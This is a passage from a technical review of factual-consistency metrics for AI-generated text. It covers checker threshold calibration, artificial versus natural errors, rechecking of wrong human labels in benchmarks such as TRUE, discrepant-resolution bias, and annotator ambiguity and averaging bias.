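A modest number of human labels can help in estimating error rates. Godbole and Jia used one system's labeled claims from RAGTruth to choose a new threshold for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, so that it flagged the same share of claims as people had labeled unsupported. They then used this threshold for the other five systems.

They compared this method with two alternatives. One picks the threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy. The other keeps the original threshold and corrects the result. If a checker flags a share *f* of all claims, catches a share *c* of the unsupported ones and wrongly flags a share *a* of the supported ones, the estimated error rate is

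(*f* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*).

For example, if a checker with *c* = 80 percent and *a* = 20 percent flags 27 percent of claims, the estimate is about 12 percent. The table shows how far the estimated error rates were from the human labels, in percentage points, averaged over the choice of labeled system:

| Part of RAGTruth | No change | Threshold matched to error rate | Threshold for balanced accuracy | Corrected count |
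|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Answers to search queries | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Texts about businesses, from data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

Matching the error rate worked best everywhere. Maximizing balanced accuracy made the estimates worse because it gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, even when unsupported claims are rare. If 2 percent of claims are unsupported, a checker that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of supported claims will flag almost 12 percent of all claims.

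The corrected count requires a good estimate of *c*, which is hard to get from a system that makes few errors. In the CNN and Daily Mail data, only 0.8 percent of GPT-3.5's claims were unsupported. Calibrating on GPT-3.5 gave an average error of 66 points for the other systems, so Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the best system.

Matching the error rate makes false alarms and missed errors cancel out in the total, but individual verdicts can still be wrong. They also cancel out only when the system being evaluated has an error rate similar to that of the system used for tuning. Suppose a checker catches 70 percent of unsupported claims, and someone tunes it on a system where 10 percent of claims are unsupported. On a system where 30 percent are unsupported, its estimate will be about 23 percent. The method also needs a numerical score, which some LLM judges don't provide.

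### Can metrics tell how wrong an answer is?

Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether scores fall steadily as an answer gets worse. They took 100 questions with answers from Google's Natural Questions dataset and had a language model paraphrase each answer. A parser then picked out details such as dates and quantities, the model ranked them by importance, and a program divided most of them into four groups. The model then replaced the groups, one after another, with plausible but false alternatives.

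In one example, the first step changes the date the Declaration of Independence was adopted from July 4 to August 5, and the second changes the year from 1776 to 1781. By the fourth step, the text describes the colonies as no longer under "Spanish rule".

The metrics compared each version with the correct answer, not with a source document, so an answer could also lose points for an omission. The results are evidence about how well methods compare two short texts, but they don't show how well those methods find support in a long document.

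Six open models served as judges and rated each answer from 1 to 5. A second approach split the answer and the reference into individual claims and checked each one separately. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, does this with GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers also built a cheaper version with an open language model and a small NLI model. Scores should fall as errors increase, so a perfect result is a correlation of −1.

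| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Six LLM judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Open model with NLI, two versions | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

The fairest comparison is for Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in both roles. τ was −0.86 when it served as the judge and −0.94 when it only split the text into claims for the NLI model.

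But the test favors methods that count claims, because the corrupted versions replace a growing share of the facts. A perfect yes-or-no checker would give the correct paraphrase a 1 and all four corrupted versions a 0, for a Pearson correlation of only −0.71, about the same as the LLM judges'. So the study shows which methods grade the amount of error well, but a method that grades it poorly may still be good at detecting inconsistency.

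Some of the corruptions are also flawed. In an answer about tie votes in the US Senate, one change turns "264 times" into "approximately 264 times", which is still true. In another answer, the first step credits a song to Henry Bishop, but the next sentence still says Foster composed it. A judge could notice that contradiction without looking at the reference.

### Are artificial errors a fair test?

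The case for artificial errors is mostly practical. According to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models and cost a lot to label. A researcher who inserts an error knows exactly where it is and can make new examples when models may have seen the old ones in training.

Belikova and Rykov (2026) object in *Mycelium* that the result may reflect how researchers made the errors, so a metric that scores well on artificial errors may not score well on natural ones. FactCC's artificial training errors had the same weakness.

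*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested how well models could mark the words in a long image caption that didn't match the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 on artificially inserted errors but 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. Checking text against a document is a different task, so the gap there may be larger or smaller. The paper still describes artificial errors as useful for comparing models, and Gemini 3 Pro did score higher than GPT-5.4 on both kinds.

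Gharsallah and colleagues had two people compare their artificial errors with errors an expert had written for 20 of the questions. The evaluators mostly found both versions acceptable. However, the expert's errors were also deliberate, so the comparison doesn't show that either version resembles the mistakes language models make on their own.

The objection applies much less to the other two studies. Godbole and Jia used existing texts, nearly all written by language models, and in Ramprasad and Wallace's corrected summaries, people had fixed real errors.

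### Which findings still apply to current metrics?

The language models in all three studies are out of date. Ramprasad and Wallace's only judge was GPT-4o-mini, Godbole and Jia's strongest was GPT-4 Turbo, and Gharsallah and colleagues used open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters as judges. Gharsallah and colleagues published their study in September 2026, but they ran the experiments in 2025 and say they haven't thoroughly tested recent reasoning models.

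Some findings don't depend on the model, because they follow from averaging over sentences, splitting documents or combining verdicts on single sentences. Other findings, such as sensitivity to paraphrase and to phrases like "the document discusses", may have weakened or disappeared in newer models.

Researchers have retested only some of this. Zahraei and colleagues (2026) found that what newer open models learned in training still interferes with their judgments. GauntletScore's two decision models still have very different error rates for supported and unsupported claims. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (2025) found that advanced checkers can catch more errors in older summaries but have trouble with false alarms.

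Nobody seems to have repeated the score-inflation experiment, or the comparison of flagged claims, with the leading judges and decision models of late 2026, although the tools to do so exist. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), for example, generates edits that reverse a text's meaning, which should change a judge's verdict. It also generates paraphrases and longer or shorter versions, which should leave the verdict unchanged.

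## How many of the human labels are wrong?

Every score so far is based on treating the human labels as correct. Researchers have since rechecked labels in six of TRUE's eleven datasets, and their results suggest that roughly 6 to 21 percent are wrong, depending on the dataset. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, even a perfect metric has only 90 percent accuracy.

These estimates are less certain than they look, because most of the rechecking covered only labels that a language model had disputed.

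### TRUE's own audit

Many of the 180 examples that ANLI, SummaC or Q² got wrong in *TRUE*'s error analysis turned out to have wrong labels, so Honovich's team also checked a random sample:

| Examples checked | Number | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three metrics | 80 | 35 (44%) |
| Missed by one or two of them | 100 | 27 (27%) |
| Drawn at random | 100 | 10 (10%) |

The rates differ because a metric that judges a text correctly will contradict a wrong label. Suppose 10 percent of labels are wrong and, whether or not the label is correct, all three metrics are right together on 50 percent of texts and wrong together on 7 percent. All three would then contradict the label on 5 percent of texts because the label is wrong (10% × 50%) and on 6.3 percent because the metrics are wrong (90% × 7%). Of the texts that all three appear to get wrong, 44 percent would have a wrong label.

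*TRUE* concludes that the high error rate applies only to hard examples, not to the datasets in general. Its own figures partly support this. The ensemble of the three metrics was right in 25,761 cases where at least one metric was wrong, and its accuracy on each dataset implies that it made about 12,000 mistakes, where at least one metric must also have been wrong. Together, these cases make up about 36 percent of the benchmark. If 27 percent of their labels are wrong, that is nearly 10 errors per 100 texts in the benchmark, which would account for all the errors found in the random sample.

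But "hard" examples in this sense make up more than a third of the data. They also determine how the metrics rank, because a text that every metric gets right doesn't distinguish between them. The label errors may therefore be concentrated in the examples where they distort the ranking most.

The random sample is also small. With 10 errors in 100, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 18 percent. If the team sampled from the pooled examples, about 60 of the 100 came from VitaminC, 17 from FEVER and only 5 from the five summarization datasets combined. The 10 percent would then mostly reflect the error rate of labels on claims about Wikipedia sentences.

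### Using language models to find errors

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, made a larger check of four TRUE datasets, one for each task. They drew 160 random examples from each dataset and proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 each judged every example with four different prompts, answering 1 for consistent or 0 for inconsistent.
2. The researchers averaged the probabilities of the eight answers. The answer with the higher average became the ensemble's verdict, and the average its confidence.
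3. Two of the paper's authors, who served as experts, independently judged the examples on which the ensemble disagreed with the original label. They saw neither the label nor the verdict.
4. The two experts discussed the examples they disagreed on and tried to settle them.
5. The expert decision became the new "gold" label. Where the ensemble had agreed with the original label, that label stayed.

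The published percentages imply these counts:

| Dataset | Labels disputed by the ensemble | Labels overturned by the experts | Error rate | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 63 of 160 | 27 | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | 55 of 160 | 34 | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | 28 of 160 | 13 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | 36 of 160 | 10 | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The last column gives the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval. VitaminC's 8.1 percent is close to the 10 percent in *TRUE*'s random sample, as one would expect if most of that sample came from VitaminC. The rates for MNBM and BEGIN are about twice as high.

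In total, the ensemble disagreed with 182 labels, and the experts overturned 84 of them, or 46 percent. (The study elsewhere gives the number of expert-annotated examples as 222, without explaining the difference.) BEGIN was the only dataset where the experts overturned more than half of the disputed labels.

One rater decided most of the labels in the version of BEGIN that TRUE uses, which may explain its high error rate. Nahum and colleagues describe the labels as the majority vote of three trained annotators, but that fits the later version of the dataset.

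### One overturned label

In one example from BEGIN, the source sentence says that Hillary Clinton, the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, took positions on political issues while serving as First Lady of Arkansas and of the United States. The generated text is "She is the nominee in 2016." TRUE labels this text inconsistent, but the ensemble gave a probability of 0.98 that it is consistent, and the experts agreed with the ensemble.

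The experts were right to correct the label. "She" refers to Clinton, the only person in the source, so the text means that Clinton is the nominee in 2016, which the source entails. The text leaves out the party and the office, but omissions don't count as inconsistencies. The present tense is awkward but adds no fact.

The cause of the original error is less clear. The rater may have overlooked the description, which is not the main point of the sentence. But TRUE also counts generic and off-topic replies as inconsistent. If the rater chose one of those categories, they may have read the source correctly, and the error arose when TRUE converted the label.

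Some labels are wrongly "inconsistent" and others are wrongly "consistent". The experts changed "inconsistent" to "consistent" in 58 percent of the corrections. An error of the other kind is an MNBM summary labeled "consistent", which says that a 15-year-old was seen "driving a taxi on a night taxi". Police had actually stopped him while he was driving a tractor as a taxi for his drunk friends.

### Model confidence

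The experts agreed with the ensemble more often when its confidence was higher. They overturned 46 percent of all disputed labels, but more than two thirds of those where its confidence was above 95 percent. A team that has time to recheck only a few labels should therefore start with the disputed labels where the model's confidence is highest. To find most of the errors, it would also need to recheck those where confidence is low, because the experts overturned some of these too.

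Nahum and colleagues also tried correcting training labels without human review. They took other examples from the same four datasets, reversed the labels where the ensemble confidently predicted the opposite, and trained a small model, DeBERTa-v3, on the result. This raised the model's ROC AUC by up to 4 percent, while reversing the same number of labels at random lowered it. Some of the improvement may be circular, because the same ensemble's predictions determined which test labels the experts could change.

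### Crowd workers, experts and models

For the study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also labeled 100 examples from each dataset, with three workers per example. The next table compares agreement within each group of annotators, measured with Fleiss's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators.

| Annotators | Examples | Agreement | κ | κ on disputed examples |
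|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, before discussion | 222 | 75.7% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | 222 | 93.2% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Crowd workers | 400 | 60.5% | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 with four prompts | 640 | 85.3% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| PaLM 2 with four prompts | 640 | 87.7% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Four different models | 640 | 77.5% | 0.52 | 0.39 |

The crowd workers agreed with each other hardly more often than chance would predict. All three gave the same answer on 40.8 percent of the examples. If each had answered "consistent" at random 69 percent of the time, the share their kappa implies, they would have been unanimous on 36 percent. Even when all three called a text consistent, both the original label and the gold label were "inconsistent" in 37.9 percent of cases.

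This result applies to minimally screened workers. They needed only 50 approved tasks, an approval rate of 97 percent and a location in the US, the UK or Australia. They received no training and took no test. The researchers rejected 1,163 submissions, almost as many as the 1,200 they accepted, often because the explanation was meaningless or copied from the text. But the workers who labeled FRANK had to pass a test first. The kappa of 0.07 is therefore a reason to avoid minimally screened labeling, but it doesn't discredit the crowd labels in TRUE.

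Nahum and colleagues describe GPT-4 and PaLM 2 as approaching the experts' level of agreement, but their figures for these models measure each model's agreement with itself under different prompts. A model that made the same mistakes every time would have a kappa of 1. It is fairer to compare agreement among different models with agreement among different experts. On the disputed examples, before any discussion, kappa was 0.39 among the models and 0.49 among the experts.

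The experts' first figure is also too low. Two authors who knew the task well disagreed on about a quarter of the examples, although the examples were unusually difficult. When they changed their answers after discussion, 69 percent of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because one of them had noticed an error that the other had missed.

The models cost far less than the crowd workers. The 1,200 accepted answers from crowd workers cost $572, about 48 cents each, while GPT-4 cost about 0.7 cents per answer.

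### New labels, new ranking

Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models against both the original and the gold labels. The last column gives each model's rank by ROC AUC before and after the correction.

| Model | ROC AUC, original labels | ROC AUC, gold labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3 → 1 |
| DeBERTa-v3, first trained on NLI | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1 → 2 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6 → 3 |
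| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.91 | 5 → 5 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 7 → 6 |
| Mistral 7B, v0.3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 8 → 7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2 → 8 |
| Mistral 7B, v0.2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 9 → 9 |

Every LLM scored higher against the gold labels than against the original ones, and both versions of DeBERTa scored lower. The two DeBERTa models had trained on other examples from these datasets, with the original labels, so they had probably learned some of the labelers' habits. Among the examples whose labels the experts overturned, 58 percent were consistent according to the gold labels, but DeBERTa-v3 called only 36 percent consistent, about the same share as among the other examples.

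This explanation is plausible, but the procedure also favors GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The experts checked only labels that both models disagreed with, so any correction made a label match the models' answer. If the experts had instead checked the labels that DeBERTa disagreed with, its accuracy could have risen but not fallen.

### Why rechecking only disagreements is misleading

Medical researchers call this problem discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, and use a third test only on the patients for whom the two disagree. The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, advises against correcting the results this way. The correction can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so it can only make the new test look better.

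In the FDA's example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9 percent. After a third test settles the nine disagreements, apparent agreement rises to 99.5 percent. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients they agreed on, and nobody rechecked those. The new test was actually right for 212 patients, or 96.4 percent.

The FDA adds that even a coin flip would improve the apparent result, as Nahum's data illustrate. The ensemble agreed with 458 of the 640 original labels, or 72 percent. After the experts corrected 84 labels, it agreed with 85 percent. If the experts had instead tossed a coin for each of the 182 disputed labels, they would have overturned about 91, and agreement would have risen to 86 percent.

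The rise in the models' scores is therefore no evidence that the labels were wrong. Better evidence comes from two people who saw neither verdict. They agreed with each other far more often than chance would predict, and they agreed with the ensemble more often when it was more confident, which also would not happen if they were guessing.

The correction exaggerates the models' accuracy by an amount that depends on how many of the 458 labels that nobody rechecked are wrong. If 5 percent are wrong, the ensemble's true accuracy is 81 percent rather than 85. If 18 percent are wrong, it is 72 percent, the same as before the correction. That many shared errors seem unlikely, so the original labels probably did understate how well the models perform, though by how much is unknown.

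If the experts' corrections are sound, the same gap makes the reported error rates lower than the true ones, because the experts never review a wrong label that the ensemble agrees with.

### When adjudicators see the model's reasons

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked two summarization datasets, QAGS-CNNDM and SummEval, with two newer models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model looked in each summary for information that the article doesn't support. It gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words it found, or answered "none". If either model disagreed with the original label, the example counted as a conflict.

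There were 41 conflicts in QAGS-CNNDM and 242 in SummEval. Two of the authors reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242:

| Who disputed the label | QAGS-CNNDM: overturned | SummEval: overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| Only Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 8 (75%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Only GPT-5 Mini | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| **Total** | **22 of 41 (54%)** | **78 of 100 (78%)** |

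The 22 overturned labels make up 9 percent of QAGS-CNNDM. If the other SummEval conflicts resembled the first 100, about 12 percent of SummEval's labels would be wrong. But the first 100 are not a random sample, and neighboring examples may involve the same articles or systems.

With the new labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-CNNDM rose from 86.0 to 90.2 percent and Gemini's from 87.7 to 96.2 percent. For SummEval, the study estimates gains of 2.3 and 3.8 points, which it describes as extending the results for the first 100 conflicts to all 242. With the study's own counts, that calculation would give gains of about 5.7 and 10.9 points instead.

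This design also rechecks only disagreements, and it has three further weaknesses. The most serious is that the adjudicators saw both models' reasons and quotations alongside the original label, but no reasons for that label, because the original annotators had left none. In 34 of the SummEval conflicts, all three original experts had rated the summary 5 out of 5 for consistency, while both models quoted something as unsupported. The adjudicators agreed with the models all 34 times. The models may have found errors that three experts overlooked, or the quotations may have persuaded the adjudicators to apply a stricter standard. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the models' reasons can influence the decision, but they had no comparison group that judged without seeing those reasons.

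The adjudicators also used their own definitions of hallucination, so an "overturned" label may be correct under TRUE's definition. In SummEval, an overturned label may also result from TRUE's strict rule for converting the experts' ratings.

If the two adjudicators could not agree, the label was decided by a majority of five votes, one each from the two adjudicators, the two models and the original label. So when both models disagreed with the original label and the adjudicators were split, the models' answer always won 3–2. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

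The blind experts in Nahum's study sided with the models in 46 percent of disputes, less than the 54 and 78 percent here. The reasons that Atasoy's adjudicators saw could explain the difference, but the models were also newer and the datasets were different.

### Errors that people overlook

Annotators miss errors, which is a good reason to show them what a model has found. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues reexamined 500 summaries labeled consistent in DeFacto, a dataset outside TRUE. They prompted an LLM to suggest as many possible errors as it could, then reviewed the suggestions themselves and found real errors in 128 summaries. Their totals imply that they dropped another 88 because they could not decide on them, so they confirmed only 284 of the labels.

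*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports the same weakness in medical text, where first-pass annotators missed both minor and major errors that adjudicators later confirmed. An LLM judge helped by suggesting more possible errors, but it could not replace the first-pass annotators, and the adjudicators sometimes disagreed.

An audit can use such suggestions and still measure how much they sway annotators. For example, it could mix in false suggestions and count how many the annotators accept, or have a second group judge the same texts without suggestions.

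### What an unbiased audit would sample

The simplest solution is to draw a random sample from each dataset, without regard to any model's predictions. Of the samples described above, only *TRUE*'s 100 random examples come close to this, and they are too few to draw conclusions about individual datasets. If a dataset's error rate is 10 percent, estimating it with a margin of error of 2 percentage points requires about 860 examples.

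Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, describe a method for evaluating medical tests that needs fewer rechecks. It divides the cases into four groups according to the two tests' results, rechecks a random sample from each group, and weights each group's results by its size. In their example with 3,000 specimens, 800 rechecks gave about the same precision as 1,450 without the grouping.

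For a consistency benchmark, the four groups would be the combinations of original label and model verdict. Nahum's team had already checked all 182 disputed examples, so it would only have needed to check a random sample of the 458 undisputed ones. Suppose the experts had checked 100 of those and found 5 wrong labels. That would suggest about 23 errors among the 458. Adding these to the 84 known errors would raise the overall error rate from 13 to 17 percent and lower the ensemble's accuracy from 85 to 81 percent. With only 100 checks, the accuracy could be anywhere from about 77 to 84 percent, but the estimate would no longer be biased in the ensemble's favor.

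The same sample could also be used to evaluate other models, as long as each undisputed example counts 4.58 times as much as a disputed one. The annotators should see both kinds of example mixed together, without the label or the verdict, and should follow TRUE's written definition.

Even then, the result would depend on the annotators. The FDA requires the third test to be a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has the condition. The closest equivalent for factual consistency is a few careful readers, who need to be able to label an example ambiguous. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) separates ambiguous examples from label errors.

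## Why do annotators disagree about consistency?

Two annotators may label the same text differently because one of them misread it, and a second look usually resolves the disagreement. A second look can't resolve it when the text has two defensible readings and the source supports only one of them. Nor can it help when an annotator reads the text correctly but applies a different rule from the one in the instructions, for example by forgiving one small error in an otherwise accurate summary.

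### Two defensible readings

Wooseok Seo, Seungju Han and colleagues looked for wrong labels and ambiguity in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They took statements from 14 benchmarks, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. They first used a language model to discard about 42 percent of the statements, mostly ones that nobody could check in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". After further filtering and balancing, 1,749 statements remained.

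Four language models then judged every statement. The team reviewed a statement only if at least one model contradicted the original label and three automatic checks found no fault with that model's reasoning. This left 344 statements. For each one, two annotators from the team read the model's reasoning and answered whether it was correct and whether any point in it was debatable:

| Annotators' answers | Verdict | Statements |
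|---|---|---|
| Both call the reasoning correct and nothing debatable | Wrong label | 117 |
| Both call the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable | Model error | 68 |
| Anything else | Ambiguous | 159 |

In the first round, the annotators agreed on only 52.4 percent of the statements. They then reviewed many of the disagreements to correct careless errors, so most of the 159 disagreements are cases where they still differed after a second look.

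That is 9.1 percent of the collection, and the wrong labels make up another 6.7 percent. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced the data and didn't review the other 1,405 statements. The annotators also saw a model's argument before deciding, which may have swayed them.

The team sorted the ambiguous statements into four kinds, with 2.5 percent left over:

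| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The source describes a fashion photographer called Richardson, and the statement is about Terry Richardson. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company says its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the statement says it apologized. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The statement is supported only if "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. |
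| Numerical | 10.1% | The source gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the statement says "around 198". |

The categories overlap. To accept the "Red Devils" statement, a reader has to know that this is a nickname for Manchester United and also work out that "United" means Manchester United and not, say, Leeds United. The numerical example hardly seems ambiguous, since "around" allows for rounding.

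A summary's grammar can also allow two readings. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, discuss a news item in which Angela Merkel speaks after Donald Trump has refused to recommit to the Paris climate deal. The summary places her remarks after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source supports the summary if Brexit is read as a separate event that also came before her remarks, but not if the phrase is read to mean that Trump commented on both subjects.

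Estimates of how common ambiguity is depend on how it is defined. Professional linguists working with Koupaee and colleagues found it in 131 of 770 sentences from meeting summaries, or 17 percent. Ding and colleagues found it in fewer than 1 percent of their sentences, but they had a separate category, Out-Dependent, for cases that depend on outside knowledge, such as the golfer's green jacket. A broad definition can also include plain errors. One of Koupaee's examples of ambiguity is a summary that says parents "jumped in" to save their son, when the source says only that they rescued him from a pit. The jump is unsupported under TRUE's strict rule.

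### What ambiguity does to the scores

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous statements to create a cleaner benchmark, ClearFacts. The ambiguous statements, with their original labels, became GrayFacts. The table gives macro-F1 for six of the nine models they compared, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Before cleaning (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) | GrayFacts |
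|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

Every score rose, and MiniCheck, the only specialized checker, fell from second to fifth. Part of its fall may come from rechecking only disputed labels, which favors models similar to the four used to identify them. The ranking excludes those four but includes some closely related models.

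The GrayFacts scores are very low, with o1's 9.4 far below what random guessing would achieve. This is largely because of how the statements were selected. A statement could enter GrayFacts only if a model had contradicted its label, so similar models will tend to contradict it too. Across the categories, o1 accepted about 86 percent of the statements, and its low score means the original annotators must have rejected most of them. The models were therefore more lenient than people on ambiguous statements. Similarly, Ding and colleagues found that the language models they tested mostly labeled Out-Dependent sentences as supported.

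Adding nine worked examples to the prompt raised the ClearFacts scores of 11 of the 12 language models. GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3 and o1 from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result. Four other sets of examples gave GPT-4o almost the same score, so the choice of examples mattered little. Seo and colleagues suspect that examples convey edge cases that are hard to describe in an instruction.

But the two prompts also state different rules. The prompt without examples allows statements that the document strongly implies. The prompt with examples tells the model to reject a statement if any of its information is missing from the document. With that prompt, o1 accepted only about 60 percent of GrayFacts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stricter rule rather than the examples, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

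### A different rule from the one stated

If the three sentences of a summary deserve the labels 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means supported, the conjunctive rule gives the summary the minimum, 0. But the average is 0.67, and an annotator who goes by overall impression might well call the summary faithful. Huajian Zhang, Yiyang Feng and Jiawei Zhou call this tendency averaging bias, and they tested whether annotators show it in their paper *Averaging Bias*.

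Most benchmarks have no human labels for single sentences, so the researchers had five small open models judge each sentence. They then calculated how strongly the human label for the whole summary correlates with the minimum of the sentence verdicts and with their mean. If annotators follow the conjunctive rule and the judge makes no mistakes, the minimum is identical to the human label and the correlation is 1. For summaries of *M* sentences, each supported with probability *p*, the correlation with the mean is lower:

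√( *M p*ᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + *p* + … + *p*ᴹ⁻¹) ).

Real judges do make mistakes, and as with SummaC's sentence scores, these hurt the minimum more than the mean. The next table applies the formulas in *Averaging Bias* to three-sentence summaries in which 80 percent of sentences are supported and the annotators follow the rule perfectly:

| Judge's error rate per sentence | Correlation with the minimum | Correlation with the mean |
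|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.46 |

If the judge errs on 20 percent of sentences, the mean wins even though nobody is averaging. A win for the mean is therefore evidence of averaging only if the judge's error rate is below a threshold, here about 15 percent. The researchers calculated a threshold of 17.5 percent for the CNN and Daily Mail part of AggreFact and 32.2 percent for AggreFact-Other, which combines other datasets. For DiverSumm, which has long summaries, and HaluEval, they found that any judge better than chance would be accurate enough. To estimate the judges' error rates, they labeled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand.

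They also reviewed "suspicious" summaries, which people had labeled faithful but in which all five judges rejected at least one sentence. The table combines both kinds of evidence:

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean wins | Minimum and mean, best judge | Suspicious share of "faithful" summaries | Rejected sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39, 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
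| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19, 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40, 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39, 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The result holds consistently on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval but only partly on the other two datasets. Even a small gap doesn't rule out that annotators averaged. In the researchers' simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 when 60 percent of the labels came from averaging.

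### How strong is the evidence for averaging?

Averaging by annotators is least convincing as an explanation for the two benchmarks with uniform results. HaluEval's labels don't come from annotators. HaluEval treats the reference summaries of news articles as faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful ones. The references contain unsupported sentences, but that isn't evidence of how people judge summaries.

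In AggreFact-Other, more than half of the sentences in the hand-labeled sample were fragments or otherwise unclear, which left only 28 for estimating the judges' error rates. The confidence intervals for three of the five judges extend above the threshold. On AggreFact-CNN, all five intervals do, although the text of *Averaging Bias* states that every interval lies below the threshold.

The thresholds also assume that the sentences in a summary are right or wrong independently of one another. In the hand-labeled sample from AggreFact-Other, 48 percent of summaries were entirely faithful, 48 percent entirely unfaithful and 4 percent mixed, though discarding fragments probably made the mixed share look too small. If two-sentence summaries divided this way, a judge with a 20 percent error rate would give a correlation of 0.63 for the minimum and 0.71 for the mean, even if annotators followed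 the rule exactly. For two of the judges, the maximum, which is the verdict on the best sentence alone, was the best predictor of the human label on AggreFact-Other. Nobody proposes the maximum as a rule for faithfulness, so noise from fragments seems a more likely explanation.

Many of the other labels depend little on an annotator's overall impression. RAGTruth's annotators marked unsupported words, and FRANK's chose error types for each sentence. Averaging is more likely in SummEval, where annotators rated whole summaries, but those ratings make up only about two fifths of AggreFact-CNN.

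The manual review is more persuasive because it found errors in texts that annotators had labeled consistent. One SummEval summary says Barcelona is six points clear, while the source says the manager is six games away from the title. Other confirmed errors are weaker evidence, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", which is website clutter that an annotator could reasonably ignore.

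The researchers repeated the test on two datasets where people had labeled individual sentences. A model split each sentence into about five smaller claims. For every judge on both datasets, the mean of its verdicts on these claims correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did. The researchers did not estimate the judges' error rates here, so the correlations alone are weak evidence. But people again confirmed errors in 4 of 10 suspicious sentences from TofuEval and 5 of 10 from MSumBench. One sentence reported unanimous support for a resolution, when the source says only that "the ayes have it". If those small samples are typical, about 5 percent of the sentences labeled faithful contain such an error.

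None of this shows whether the annotators noticed the errors. An annotator who sees the wrong number and accepts it is applying a different rule, while one who misses it has made a mistake. Both would produce labels that look like averages, because a summary with one error is easier to forgive or misjudge than a summary with three. Asking annotators to list the errors they found would distinguish the two cases.

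### Why agreement can reward leniency

The cause makes no difference to someone who ranks metrics by their agreement with these labels. Suppose a benchmark has 100 three-sentence summaries. Fifty are fully supported, 30 contain one unsupported sentence, and 20 contain two or three. The annotators label as consistent the 50 fully supported summaries and 20 of the 30 with one unsupported sentence.

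A checker that applies the conjunctive rule perfectly matches the annotators' labels on 80 summaries. A checker that passes any summary with a majority of supported sentences matches them on 90, so it scores higher even though it misses all 30 single errors. A model trained on the same labels will learn the same leniency. Lenient labels may also be part of the reason, besides noise in individual scores, that SummaC did better with the average of its sentence scores than with the minimum.

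### Removing the ambiguous examples

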